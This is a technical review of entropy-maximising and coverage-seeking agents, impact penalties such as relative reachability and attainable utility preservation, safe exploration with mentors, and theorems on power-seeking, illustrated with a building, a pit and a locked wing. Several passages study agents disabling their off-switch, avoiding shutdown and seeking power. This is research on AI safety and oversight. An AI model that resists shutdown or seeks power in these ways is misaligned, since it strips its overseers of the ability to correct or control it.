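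The results change when the objective adds up entropy along the path instead of measuring how evenly the visits are spread. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose such an objective as a theory of animal and artificial behaviour, and call it the maximum occupancy principle. The agent maximises

V(s) = E[ Σ γ^t · (α · H(A | s_t) + β · H(S' | s_t, a_t)) ], with t running from 0 to infinity

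H(A | s) is the randomness of the agent's action in state s, and H(S' | s, a) is the randomness of the next state after action a. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of this kind is the only smooth measure that is higher for rare paths than for common ones and adds up over the parts of a path.

In their model, a dead agent's only action is to stay where it is. It collects no more entropy of either kind, so death has a value of zero. They conclude that agents with this objective avoid death without being instructed to.

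How strongly they avoid it follows from the optimal policy, which takes each action with a probability proportional to

exp( (β · H(S' | s, a) + γ · Σ p(s' | s, a) · V(s')) / α ), with the sum running over all next states s'

The exponent for a step into the pit is zero, so after normalisation the agent enters the pit with probability exp(−V(s)/α). In the building, it can move to any of the four plain rooms (including the one it is in) or to the pit. With γ = 0.99 and α = 1, the value of a plain room is about 100 · ln 4 = 138.6, so the agent enters the pit with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ per step. This probability rises as the agent gives less weight to future rewards, to about one in a million with γ = 0.9 and 5.6% with γ = 0.5.

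Avoiding such states also depends on the run having no known end. Without discounting, an agent that knows the run lasts 100 steps ends up in the pit in a quarter of its runs. Three quarters of these entries happen on the last move, when there is no future entropy to lose and the pit is just one of five options. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues avoid this by using an infinite horizon.

Under this objective, the agent avoids only states where it has nothing left to do. The hot room counts the same as any other room, so an agent in the same building would enter it with probability 1/5 at each step.

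Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested the principle in simulations. In the first, an agent moved through four rooms with a small food source in each, and died if its energy ran out. It visited every location unless the food gave little energy, and it headed straight for food when its energy was low. An agent that moved at random starved before it had seen much. In the second, a mouse with the same objective lured a cat around an obstacle to clear the way to the food, and went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. In the third, an agent controlling a cart with a pole on it died if the pole tilted by more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge, and it kept the pole swinging widely within those limits. A simulated four-legged robot also learned, without any reward, to stay upright and walk.

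These tests show that the agent can survive for a long time while behaving in varied ways, but they are weaker evidence that it is safe. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues mainly compared it with agents rewarded for food or survival, and added enough random actions to those agents to match the lifetimes of the entropy-seeking ones. They describe the resulting behaviour as "somewhat risky", for example when the cart comes close to the edge.

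*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), extends the principle to agents that cannot see everything. In a 5 × 5 grid, the agent could tell whether a food source was full only by going there. It planned using its estimate of the probability that each source was full, and switched between the two sources according to its energy and beliefs. An agent that followed active inference, a theory in which agents seek information and preferred outcomes, mostly stayed near one source. So did an agent that maximised empowerment, its influence over what it will observe. The maximum-occupancy agent still depended on a condition that Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set in the calculation, which gave states without energy a value of zero.

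### Whether death is worth nothing

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, objects to this assumption. He treats empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy as three ways of maximising entropy under a constraint. The constraint is explicit in the first two. An empowered agent must keep its observations controllable, and an active inference agent must stay close to the outcomes its model prefers. Kiefer argues that maximum occupancy, which appears to have no constraint, has a hidden one in the division of the world into an agent that acts and an environment that responds.

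When a living thing dies, its body breaks down and its matter can take many more arrangements than before, so death is not a state of zero entropy. Kiefer concludes that death ought to attract a pure entropy maximiser unless the designer has built in a distinction between the agent and its surroundings.

Suppose the agent is wrecked when it falls into the pit, and the model's state includes the arrangement of the debris. If the debris shifts at random among 1,000 arrangements at each step, the pit yields ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats of state entropy per step, against ln 4 = 1.386 nats of action entropy in the plain rooms. With α = β = 1, the agent would go straight to the pit. The objection is weaker when β is zero, as in most of the experiments of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, because a wrecked agent has no actions to choose from and so gains no action entropy. The problem did appear on a smaller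 scale when they made half of the cart's track unpredictable. Agents with a higher β spent more time in that half, which could shorten their lives considerably.

Even with β = 0, the pit's value of zero depends on how the designer counts actions. If the agent in the pit can still choose among five actions, none with any effect, it can collect ln 5 = 1.609 nats of action entropy per step there. The pit is then worth as much as any other room, and the agent enters it with probability 1/5 at each step. A penalty of 1.609 per step in the pit would bring its value back to zero. A designer who models the agent there as having only one action is in effect imposing that penalty.

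### Action entropy with a penalty for failure

Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study the explicit version of this penalty in *Viability of Future Actions*. Their agent has a task reward, a bonus for policy entropy and a penalty for failure:

maximise E[task reward] + α · E[policy entropy] − p · E[failure cost]

All three totals are discounted. The weight α is the temperature, and p is the size of the penalty. An action is viable if, after taking it, the agent can still avoid failure forever.

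Unlike an agent that maximises state entropy, one that maximises policy entropy prefers to move away from danger, because a safe policy can have at most ln(n) nats of entropy in a state with n viable actions. On a grid, the agent has four viable moves in the open and can reach ln 4 = 1.386 nats, but next to a cliff it has three and can reach only ln 3 = 1.099. Squares two steps from the cliff also become less attractive, because some of the moves from them lead to the edge, and the effect spreads outwards.

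Massiani and colleagues prove that for any temperature and any δ above zero, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each action that makes failure unavoidable at or below δ. No finite penalty reduces that probability to zero, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. But once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe, so an operator can get a safe policy by always taking that action. This guarantee requires a finite environment in which each action has a fixed result.

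Experiments tested how well such policies withstand disturbances. Agents trained without noise, then were tested over 100 runs with random noise added to their actions to see how often they avoided failure. The first task was a pendulum that earned more reward the closer it leaned to 40 degrees, an angle from which it could not recover. Agents trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood more noise. The second task was a one-legged hopping robot. Higher temperatures made it more robust but slower, and at some settings it stood still.

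Raising the temperature weakens the effect of the penalty. In the cliff environment, raising the temperature while the penalty stayed fixed eventually made the policy less safe. For example, suppose the agent keeps its five useless actions in the pit, incurs a penalty of 1.609 per step there and has a discount factor of 0.99. At a temperature of 1 it practically never enters the pit. At a temperature of 10 it enters with about 7% probability per step, and at 100 with about 19%, close to the 20% of an agent that faces no penalty. A designer who raises the temperature to make the agent more cautious therefore has to raise the penalty too.

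### Agents that must try everything

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows where the pit is. An agent that does not know may fall in while finding out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a broad class of learning agents cannot avoid such accidents forever.

Their agents maximise a reward between 0 and 1 in a single run that never ends or resets. The environment can be any environment with computable probabilities. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value achievable from its current position. This requirement is modest because an agent in a trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible within the trap.

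The theorem also assumes that, in the true environment, the agent's expected future reward does not approach the maximum (the No Heaven Assumption). Under these conditions, every event definable over the agent's history either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if the agent keeps encountering a recognisable situation from which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some probability ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or no longer able to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

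The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must try every course of action infinitely often in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it gave up on one after n − 1 attempts. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but pays the maximum reward for ever after the n-th attempt. In that environment, the agent would forgo a large reward again and again, so it would not be asymptotically optimal.
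2. Each attempt at a course of action that could destroy the agent succeeds with probability at least ε, so the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 1%, this is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500.

Similarly, an agent that meets a weaker form of optimality, in which the shortfall vanishes only on average over time, either causes the event or loses regular access to it.

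The theorem does not apply directly to state-entropy agents, which have no reward to optimize. Its setting is closer to reward-free exploration, where the agent must also prepare for possibilities it has no reason to expect. In both cases the danger comes from requiring the agent to perform well across too many possibilities. If the designer tells the agent that there is nothing good at the bottom of the pit, the agent can rule out the environments that force it to keep checking, and the proof no longer works.

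The conclusion also depends heavily on the word "incapacitated". If the agent could brick up the pit, its fall would become inaccessible without harming it. Cohen and colleagues argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, losing every means of destroying itself would be a huge loss of ability. That is plausible, since such an agent can come to harm in many ways, but it is a judgement about the real world and not part of the proof. The theorem also gives no time limit, so it does not show that destruction comes soon.

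The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up on asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever, and the agent initially thinks the chance of 0 forever is one half. At the start, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, more than the safe 0.5. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so an agent that weighs the probabilities stops exploring permanently. It may miss a reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when exploring can be fatal.

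### Asking for help

The paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor's behavior if the mentor acted for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action that looks best given what it knows. With probability 1, the chance of handing over control falls to zero and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, provided that the discounting limits how far ahead Mentee looks and its initial beliefs allow for the true environment and the true mentor.

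In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into a trap. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of its steps. The guarantee covers only exploration, and Cohen and colleagues note that Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own and generalises wrongly from what it has seen.

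*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a guarantee that the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero, whereas many earlier results imply only that the average chance per step does. If the chance of falling into the pit is 1/t at step t, the average goes to zero but the agent almost surely falls in. The paper also contrasts its approach with work on constrained MDPs, where the agent typically knows a strictly safe policy, starts afresh after each run and observes the costs. An agent facing a pit for the first time may lack all three.

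*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the idea to MDPs with irreversible steps. The agent can ask a mentor for help and transfer what it learns between similar states. Both its total shortfall in reward and the number of questions it asks grow more slowly than the number of steps, so it asks for help less and less often.

Without a mentor, an agent might instead decline to act whenever a situation looks unfamiliar, for a reward of zero, as in Liaw and Plaut's *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025). Acting can earn at most 1 but may lose any amount. This approach works only if the agent starts close enough to familiar situations. If every situation is far from anything it knows, it cannot explore safely, and no algorithm can make its average shortfall shrink to zero. An agent at an untried door in the building is in much the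 same position as it is under the certification methods.

All these replies address accidents caused by ignorance, so they would help a coverage-seeking agent only while it is still learning which door leads to the pit. Once it knows, it has no reason to ask the mentor, and its best plan for a 100-step run is still to enter the pit at step 80. The mentor could prevent this only by forbidding entry, which amounts to a budget of zero entries.

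## Coverage bonuses combined with penalties for changing what can be reached

A budget of zero entries keeps the agent out of the pit only if the designer knows about the pit and has included it in the constraint. Impact penalties are meant to avoid listing hazards one by one. They reduce the agent's reward for any action that changes what it can still reach or achieve, compared with a baseline. Researchers designed them for agents with a task, such as a robot that has to carry a box across a room without breaking a vase. An agent whose goal is to go everywhere has more reason to take such actions despite the penalty.

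### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from a measure of how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ_r^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the state, and γ_r is a discount factor. With γ_r = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, a state two steps away has 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With γ_r = 1, R is the probability of ever reaching the state.

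The penalty compares the current state s_t with a baseline state s'_t and averages the losses in reachability:

d(s_t; s'_t) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(0, R(s'_t; s) − R(s_t; s)), with the sum running over all states s

At every step, the agent receives its usual reward minus β · d. In the building with the pit, the undiscounted penalty for stepping into the pit is 4/5 = 0.8, because the agent can no longer reach four of the five states. The penalty therefore applies to the pit even if the designer never thought of it, but not to the hot room, which the agent can leave at any time.

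Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines:

- Starting state: the state in which the agent began.
- Inaction: the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- Stepwise inaction: the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

After an agent falls into the pit, either of the first two baselines penalizes it by 0.8 at every remaining step, whereas the stepwise baseline penalizes it only once. The stepwise baseline therefore acts as a penalty per entry, which is the kind that limits how many agents the operator loses.

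The other two baselines also caused odd behaviour in small grid worlds, where Krakovna and colleagues tested a simple learning agent with 20 random seeds. In one world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. With the starting-state baseline, the relative-reachability agent took the dish off the belt, because once the customer ate it, the agent could no longer reach any state in which the dish existed. In another, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline avoided both faults.

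A third environment tested the measure of loss. The agent had to push a box out of its way, either sideways or into a corner from which it could never retrieve it. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, was at its maximum for both moves, so the agent took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability penalized the corner move more, and the agent avoided it.

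### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure what the agent can achieve instead of where it can go. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which may be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most discounted reward of kind i that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

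R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅), with both sums running over the auxiliary rewards

The absolute value penalizes gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues want this because an agent about to be shut down can gain a great deal by preventing the shutdown. If only losses counted, it could do so without penalty.

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tests AUP in five grid worlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, saving a vase and then putting it back where it would break, and blocking a pallet that was on its way to someone. The full version of AUP used the stepwise baseline, penalized both gains and losses in attainable utility, and planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

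| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
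| AUP, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains in reachability. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to protect the crate, which suggests that losing one option usually means losing many others.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* to measure side effects, which they called a large unsolved problem. The agent moves around a grid of living and dead cells and earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. The side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns unrelated to its task. AUP needed only one auxiliary reward. To create it, Turner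 and colleagues let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress its observations into one number. The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Points, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, new cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |
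| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

With a cruder penalty on every changed cell, the agent caused even fewer side effects in some of these tasks, but it earned fewer points, and usually none where new cells appeared at random.

The weight λ is hard to set. At five times the default, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ while the agent operates, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The results also apply only to the trained policy. Turner and colleagues note that the agent can still make serious mistakes during training, and it received no penalty during its first 100,000 random steps.

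### The one-way door

Suppose the wing is already unlocked and has a single door. In a run of 160 steps, the agent can spend 10 steps in each of the 16 rooms, which gives the maximum entropy of ln 16 = 2.773. If the door works both ways, the agent can visit the rooms in any order. If the door shuts for good behind the agent, it can still reach the maximum by spending its first 40 steps in the plain rooms and the other 120 in the wing. Entropy doesn't depend on the order of visits, so it doesn't penalize closing off the plain rooms.

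Relative reachability does penalize going through the one-way door. The agent loses access to 4 of the 16 rooms, for an undiscounted penalty of 0.25. Staying out limits it to the plain rooms, where its entropy is at most 1.386, so going through gains 2.773 − 1.386 = 1.386 nats. With the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs the penalty once and stays out only if β is above 1.386/0.25, or about 5.5. With the other two baselines, it incurs a penalty of 0.25β for every step in the wing, so it stays out if β is above about 0.12. At β = 0.05, it goes through with about 46 steps left.

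These thresholds apply to an agent that maximises the entropy of each run. Under the pooled objective, the agent can go through the door in some runs and not others. With the stepwise baseline, it does so in 43% of runs at β = 5.5 and in 2% at β = 20. The penalty depends only on the state and the action, so it is a cost like any other with β as its multiplier, and no finite β stops the agent from ever crossing. A designer could instead put a budget on the penalty, and an average of 0.0125 per run would allow one crossing in 20 runs.

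If the building also has a two-way door to the wing, even a tiny β makes the agent choose it, because both doors allow the same entropy and only the one-way door incurs a penalty. Impact penalties reduce coverage least where a reversible route reaches the same states, as in the box world.

### Why gains in options barely register

Unlocking the wing increases the number of rooms the agent can walk into from 4 to 16. Undiscounted reachability does not increase, because the agent could already reach the wing by unlocking it first. More generally, if the agent can reach a state after taking a step, it could already reach that state before, by taking the step. Without discounting, the set of reachable states can therefore shrink but not grow. When outcomes are random, a lucky one can raise the probability of reaching a particular state, but the average probability over all outcomes cannot rise.

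Reachability can increase only with discounting, which makes it depend on how soon the agent can get somewhere. With γ_r = 0.9, unlocking raises the reachability of each wing room from 0.81 to 0.9, because the wing is one step away instead of two. The table shows the penalty for three kinds of step under the stepwise baseline, averaged over the 16 rooms.

| Step | Losses only, γ_r = 0.9 | Any change, γ_r = 0.9 | Any change, γ_r = 0.99 | Any change, undiscounted |
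|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between plain rooms | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Unlocking the wing | 0 | 0.068 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Going through the one-way door | 0.231 | 0.238 | 0.249 | 0.250 |

The penalty for unlocking vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1, while the penalty for the one-way door hardly changes. A designer could raise β until the agent no longer gains by unlocking, but this also penalises ordinary movement more heavily. With γ_r = 0.9, an agent that maximises the entropy of a single run stops unlocking the wing at a β of about 6.6, when the penalty for each move between rooms is 0.08 nats. Above a β of about 55, it never leaves its first room, much like the SafeLife agent that stopped moving.

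Attainable utility has the same weakness. Turner and colleagues noticed it in the off-switch world, where the agent has two steps to disable the switch before it is shut down. At the first step, Q_i(s, ∅) is the value of doing nothing now and acting optimally afterwards, which includes the option of disabling the switch one step later. Disabling it immediately therefore counts as gaining one step's reward instead of all future reward. With their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty is 1 instead of 250. This is why model-free AUP failed the test.

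The full version corrects this by comparing outcomes after the agent does nothing for several steps, by which time the agent that left the switch alone has been shut down. This does not help with the locked wing. The agent can still unlock it however long it waits, so unlocking it now saves only one step. Penalizing gains works when an opportunity is about to expire, as with a shutdown, but mostly misses opportunities that will still be there later. In a world with an off-switch, even the undiscounted measure of Krakovna and colleagues showed a gain, because the baseline lost options.

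Turner and colleagues also prove a bound that keeps the penalty small for any step the agent can undo. If the agent can get from one state to another and back within k steps each way, the value of an auxiliary reward between 0 and 1 changes by at most (1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ). With the discount factor of 0.97 they used in SafeLife and a door that the agent can lock again in one step, the value changes by at most 1, out of a maximum of about 33. They see the bound as an advantage because the agent can move crates freely if it can put them back. But the bound also applies to opening the wing, so the penalty for that is small too.

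The penalty is higher if the agent cannot lock the wing again and the state records whether the lock is open. There are then 20 states, 4 for the plain rooms with the lock closed and 16 for all the rooms with it open. Unlocking makes the first 4 unreachable, for an undiscounted penalty of 4/20 = 0.2. This penalizes the agent for losing the closed-lock states rather than for opening up new rooms, so the penalty falls as the wing gets larger. If the wing had one room instead of 12, the penalty would be 4/9 = 0.44.

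### Where the two objectives pull together and apart

Coverage bonuses and impact penalties favor the same behavior when the agent has a long horizon. If the agent maximises the long-run entropy of each run, going through the one-way door limits it to ln 12 = 2.485 nats, while a two-way door allows 2.773. So even without a penalty, the agent gains 0.288 nats by using the door that lets it return. For the same reason, it avoids absorbing states such as the pit.

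The coverage bonus and the impact penalty conflict when reaching new states means losing access to others. If the one-way door is the only way into the wing, a coverage-seeking agent with a long horizon still goes through, because 12 rooms offer more coverage than 4. Such an agent therefore avoids dead ends but not one-way doors into larger areas, while the impact penalty discourages both.

The bonus and the penalty also conflict when the agent can change things in its environment. Suppose one of the plain rooms contains a vase, and the state records whether the vase is intact. The four rooms now correspond to eight states. An agent that breaks the vase halfway through the run can visit all eight equally often, which raises its entropy from 1.386 to ln 8 = 2.079. Breaking the vase makes half the states unreachable, so with the stepwise baseline, β must exceed 1.39 to deter the agent from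 breaking it. If the state records more about the environment, the agent can raise its entropy through more changes of this kind.

Some exploration methods reward change directly. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, pay the agent a bonus of

‖φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)‖ / √N(s_{t+1})

Here φ is a learned summary of the state that mostly keeps what the agent can influence, and N is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in the current run. The square root stops the agent from collecting the bonus repeatedly by going back and forth. In a maze with several rooms, the average bonus was 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. A bonus for surprising outcomes was about 0.005 for each of these actions.

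Raileanu and Rocktäschel also trained agents without any task reward in mazes that changed every run. Within 200 steps, RIDE's agent explored all ten rooms, while agents with three other novelty or curiosity bonuses got no further than the fourth, third and second rooms. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly rewards an agent for influence over its environment. In the building, such an agent would receive its highest bonus for unlocking the wing, the step AUP would penalize. Raileanu and Rocktäschel leave distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact to future work.

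### Learning what can be undone

Other methods learn from experience which steps the agent can reverse. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, train a network to predict which of two events from past runs came first. If a glass falls and shatters, the intact glass always comes first, so the network can predict the order with confidence. But a rubber ball may be on the table before or after it is on the floor, so the network can only guess. The method treats a step as irreversible if the network's confidence in the order is above a threshold.

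*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes two ways to use this estimate. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each irreversible step. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) rejects such steps and makes the agent choose again. If the door in the building is one-way, the network would learn that the plain rooms always come before the wing. RAC would then keep the agent out of the wing, while RAE would do so in a single run only if its penalty exceeded 1.386 nats. The network would also classify permanently unlocking the wing as irreversible, because the closed lock always comes first.

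The puzzle game Sokoban shows why a designer might prefer the penalty. The player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back. Only about 1% of moves are irreversible, but Ferret estimates that about half of the levels require at least one, and RAC would have made those levels impossible. An agent with RAE got stuck less often than one without it and solved almost all levels, so the penalty did not stop it from making the necessary moves.

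*Learning to Undo* (2025) points out that the estimate's fixed time window and single threshold suit some situations better than others. The window misses long return paths, such as the 17 actions needed to reverse one Sokoban position. The paper replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent has returned, and adds a step that undoes mistakes.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a second policy whose only goal is to return the agent to its starting state. Before each step, the method estimates how likely this reset policy is to succeed afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the agent skips the step and the reset policy takes over. In a grid world with absorbing states, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing the agent down. A simulated robot that learned to run on a cliff needed about a tenth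 as many manual resets as with ordinary training, and ended up running better.

The reset policy learns which actions it cannot undo by trying and failing to undo them. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent cannot avoid a dangerous state until it has entered that state or a similar one. Too much caution also hinders exploration. When they trained several copies of the reset estimate in the grid world, the only agent that explored efficiently was the one that continued as long as at least one copy's estimate was above the threshold. In the building, this method would allow the two-way door and, once the agent had learned that it could not return, block the one-way door at any threshold above zero.

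No published experiment appears to combine a coverage bonus with an impact penalty, possibly in part because researchers study impact penalties and safe exploration separately. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) covers only side effects that a perfectly optimised agent would still cause, and leaves those of learning and exploration to work on safe exploration. These two kinds of side effect are the same for a coverage-seeking agent, because exploring is its objective and a perfectly optimised agent still goes through the one-way door.

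The nearest test is Ferret's experiment with Cartpole, in which an agent balances a pole on a cart. An agent that acted at random, guided only by RAC, kept the pole up for the maximum of 50,000 steps, while standard agents trained on the task typically scored less than 3,000. But irreversible steps in Cartpole tend to make the pole fall, and the task has no equivalent of the one-way door, an irreversible step that opens up more than it closes off.

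## Whether cost limits stop coverage seeking from expanding an agent's power

Unlocking the wing damages nothing, so a designer listing hazards would probably omit it. Yet it lets the agent reach 16 rooms instead of 4, which several researchers would call a gain in power. A cost limit prevents such gains only if it applies to them and is strict enough to outweigh the extra coverage.

### Power as average success over many goals

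Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A goal here is a reward for each state. For each goal they take V*_R(s), the most discounted reward that the agent could collect from its current state s, and then average over goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control its current state. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

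Suppose the reward of each room is drawn at random between 0 and 1. An agent that can move to any of n rooms in one step, and stay there, can always collect the best of the n rewards, so its power is n/(n + 1). That is 0.8 with the four plain rooms, 0.941 with 16 rooms, and 0.5 in the pit. A cruder measure, the number of states the agent can still reach, gives 4, 16 and 1.

The unlocking itself barely changes either measure, because an agent that can open the lock already has access to the wing. Impact penalties fail to capture it for the same reason. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their power differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the agent can lock the wing again, unlocking it therefore changes its power by at most 0.01 with γ = 0.99.

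For this reason they treat power-seeking as relative. One action seeks more power than another if it leads to states with more power. If the lock jams permanently unless the agent opens it on its first move, opening it leaves the agent with a power of 0.941, and ignoring it leaves 0.8. If the agent can open the lock at any time, opening it sharply increases only the number of rooms the agent can enter in one step.

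### What the power-seeking theorems assume

The theorems show which choices suit most goals. Suppose an agent must choose between staying forever in the 4 plain rooms or in the 12 rooms of the wing, and maximises its long-run average reward. Its best plan is to go to the room with the highest reward and stay there. If that is a plain room, swapping the rewards of the four plain rooms with those of four wing rooms makes the wing the better choice. Turner and colleagues use swaps like this to prove that, for any reward function, the larger region is the better choice in at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the smaller one. With 16 different rewards, the wing is the better choice in 75% of arrangements. By the same reasoning, an agent that can choose between the plain rooms and the pit avoids the pit in 80% of arrangements. A state in which the agent is permanently switched off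 resembles the pit, so they conclude that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

The proofs assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, a fixed reward for each state, and an optimal policy. They also assume a symmetry in which the larger region contains a copy of the smaller one, as the wing contains groups of four connected rooms.

State entropy does not fit the theory, because no fixed reward can generally replace it. The theory also excludes any visit distribution that no reward function makes uniquely best. Moving back and forth between two rooms produces such a distribution, since staying in the better room is at least as good, yet coverage requires this kind of behaviour. Counting rearrangements is uninformative for entropy, which has the same value however one relabels the rooms.

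*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement of optimality and considers any procedure that turns a parameter, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is retargetable if, whenever a setting of the parameter favours the smaller set of outcomes, rearranging that setting in a fixed way favours the larger set. If n rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, the settings that favour the larger set outnumber the others by at least n to 1. A procedure that picks an outcome at random qualifies trivially, because it favours the larger set at every setting, but one that always picks the same outcome from the smaller set does not qualify.

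A coverage-seeking agent resembles the random picker. Once the wing is open, it spends 75% of its time there, and it has no reward function that could change this. For such an agent, the theorem adds nothing to the calculation.

The counting argument is more useful if the parameter is the designer's list of costs. Suppose the wing is already open and the designer distributes 16 costs over the 16 rooms under a fixed budget. If one arrangement keeps the agent mostly in the plain rooms, swapping those rooms' costs with the costs of any of three separate groups of four wing rooms would keep it mostly in the wing. Arrangements that keep the agent mostly in the wing therefore outnumber those that keep it mostly in the plain rooms by at least three to one, so costs chosen with other hazards in mind are unlikely to confine the agent by luck. The argument does not apply to a designer who knows about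 the wing and deliberately puts the costs there.

Coverage can also increase power-seeking later, when the agent gets a task. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable because they explore better. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from a series of rooms. DQN, an early deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, never left the first room, so rewards for items elsewhere could not draw it to other rooms. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms will fetch a sword if the designer makes the sword worth more than the key in the first room. Similarly, an agent that has learned to cover all 16 rooms can use the wing for any later task that rewards doing so, whereas an agent kept out of the wing would first have to discover it.

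### The dispute over power-seeking by default

Recent papers differ on how much such theorems predict. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the claim without assuming a Markov decision process. His agent follows a finite decision tree to a final outcome and maximises expected utility. Because its goals are unknown, he treats any assignment of utilities to outcomes as equally likely as any rearrangement of those utilities. He defines power by the set of probability distributions over outcomes (lotteries) that the agent can bring about.

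Three versions of this definition give results of different strength:

- If one option allows every lottery that another allows and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it.
- If the larger set also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.
- If the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but perhaps no more likely.

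Unlocking the wing is an example of the first kind. The agent keeps every lottery over the plain rooms and gains lotteries over the wing. If no two rooms have the same utility, its favourite room is in the wing with probability 3/4. If its favourite is a plain room, it is indifferent to unlocking the wing, and Tarsney assumes that it then chooses at random, so it unlocks the wing with probability 7/8 overall. The second version does not apply, because a lottery that gives the wing no chance lies on the edge of the larger set. Tarsney also proves that no version of power that agents generally pursue can rank every pair of options. He thinks the result predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

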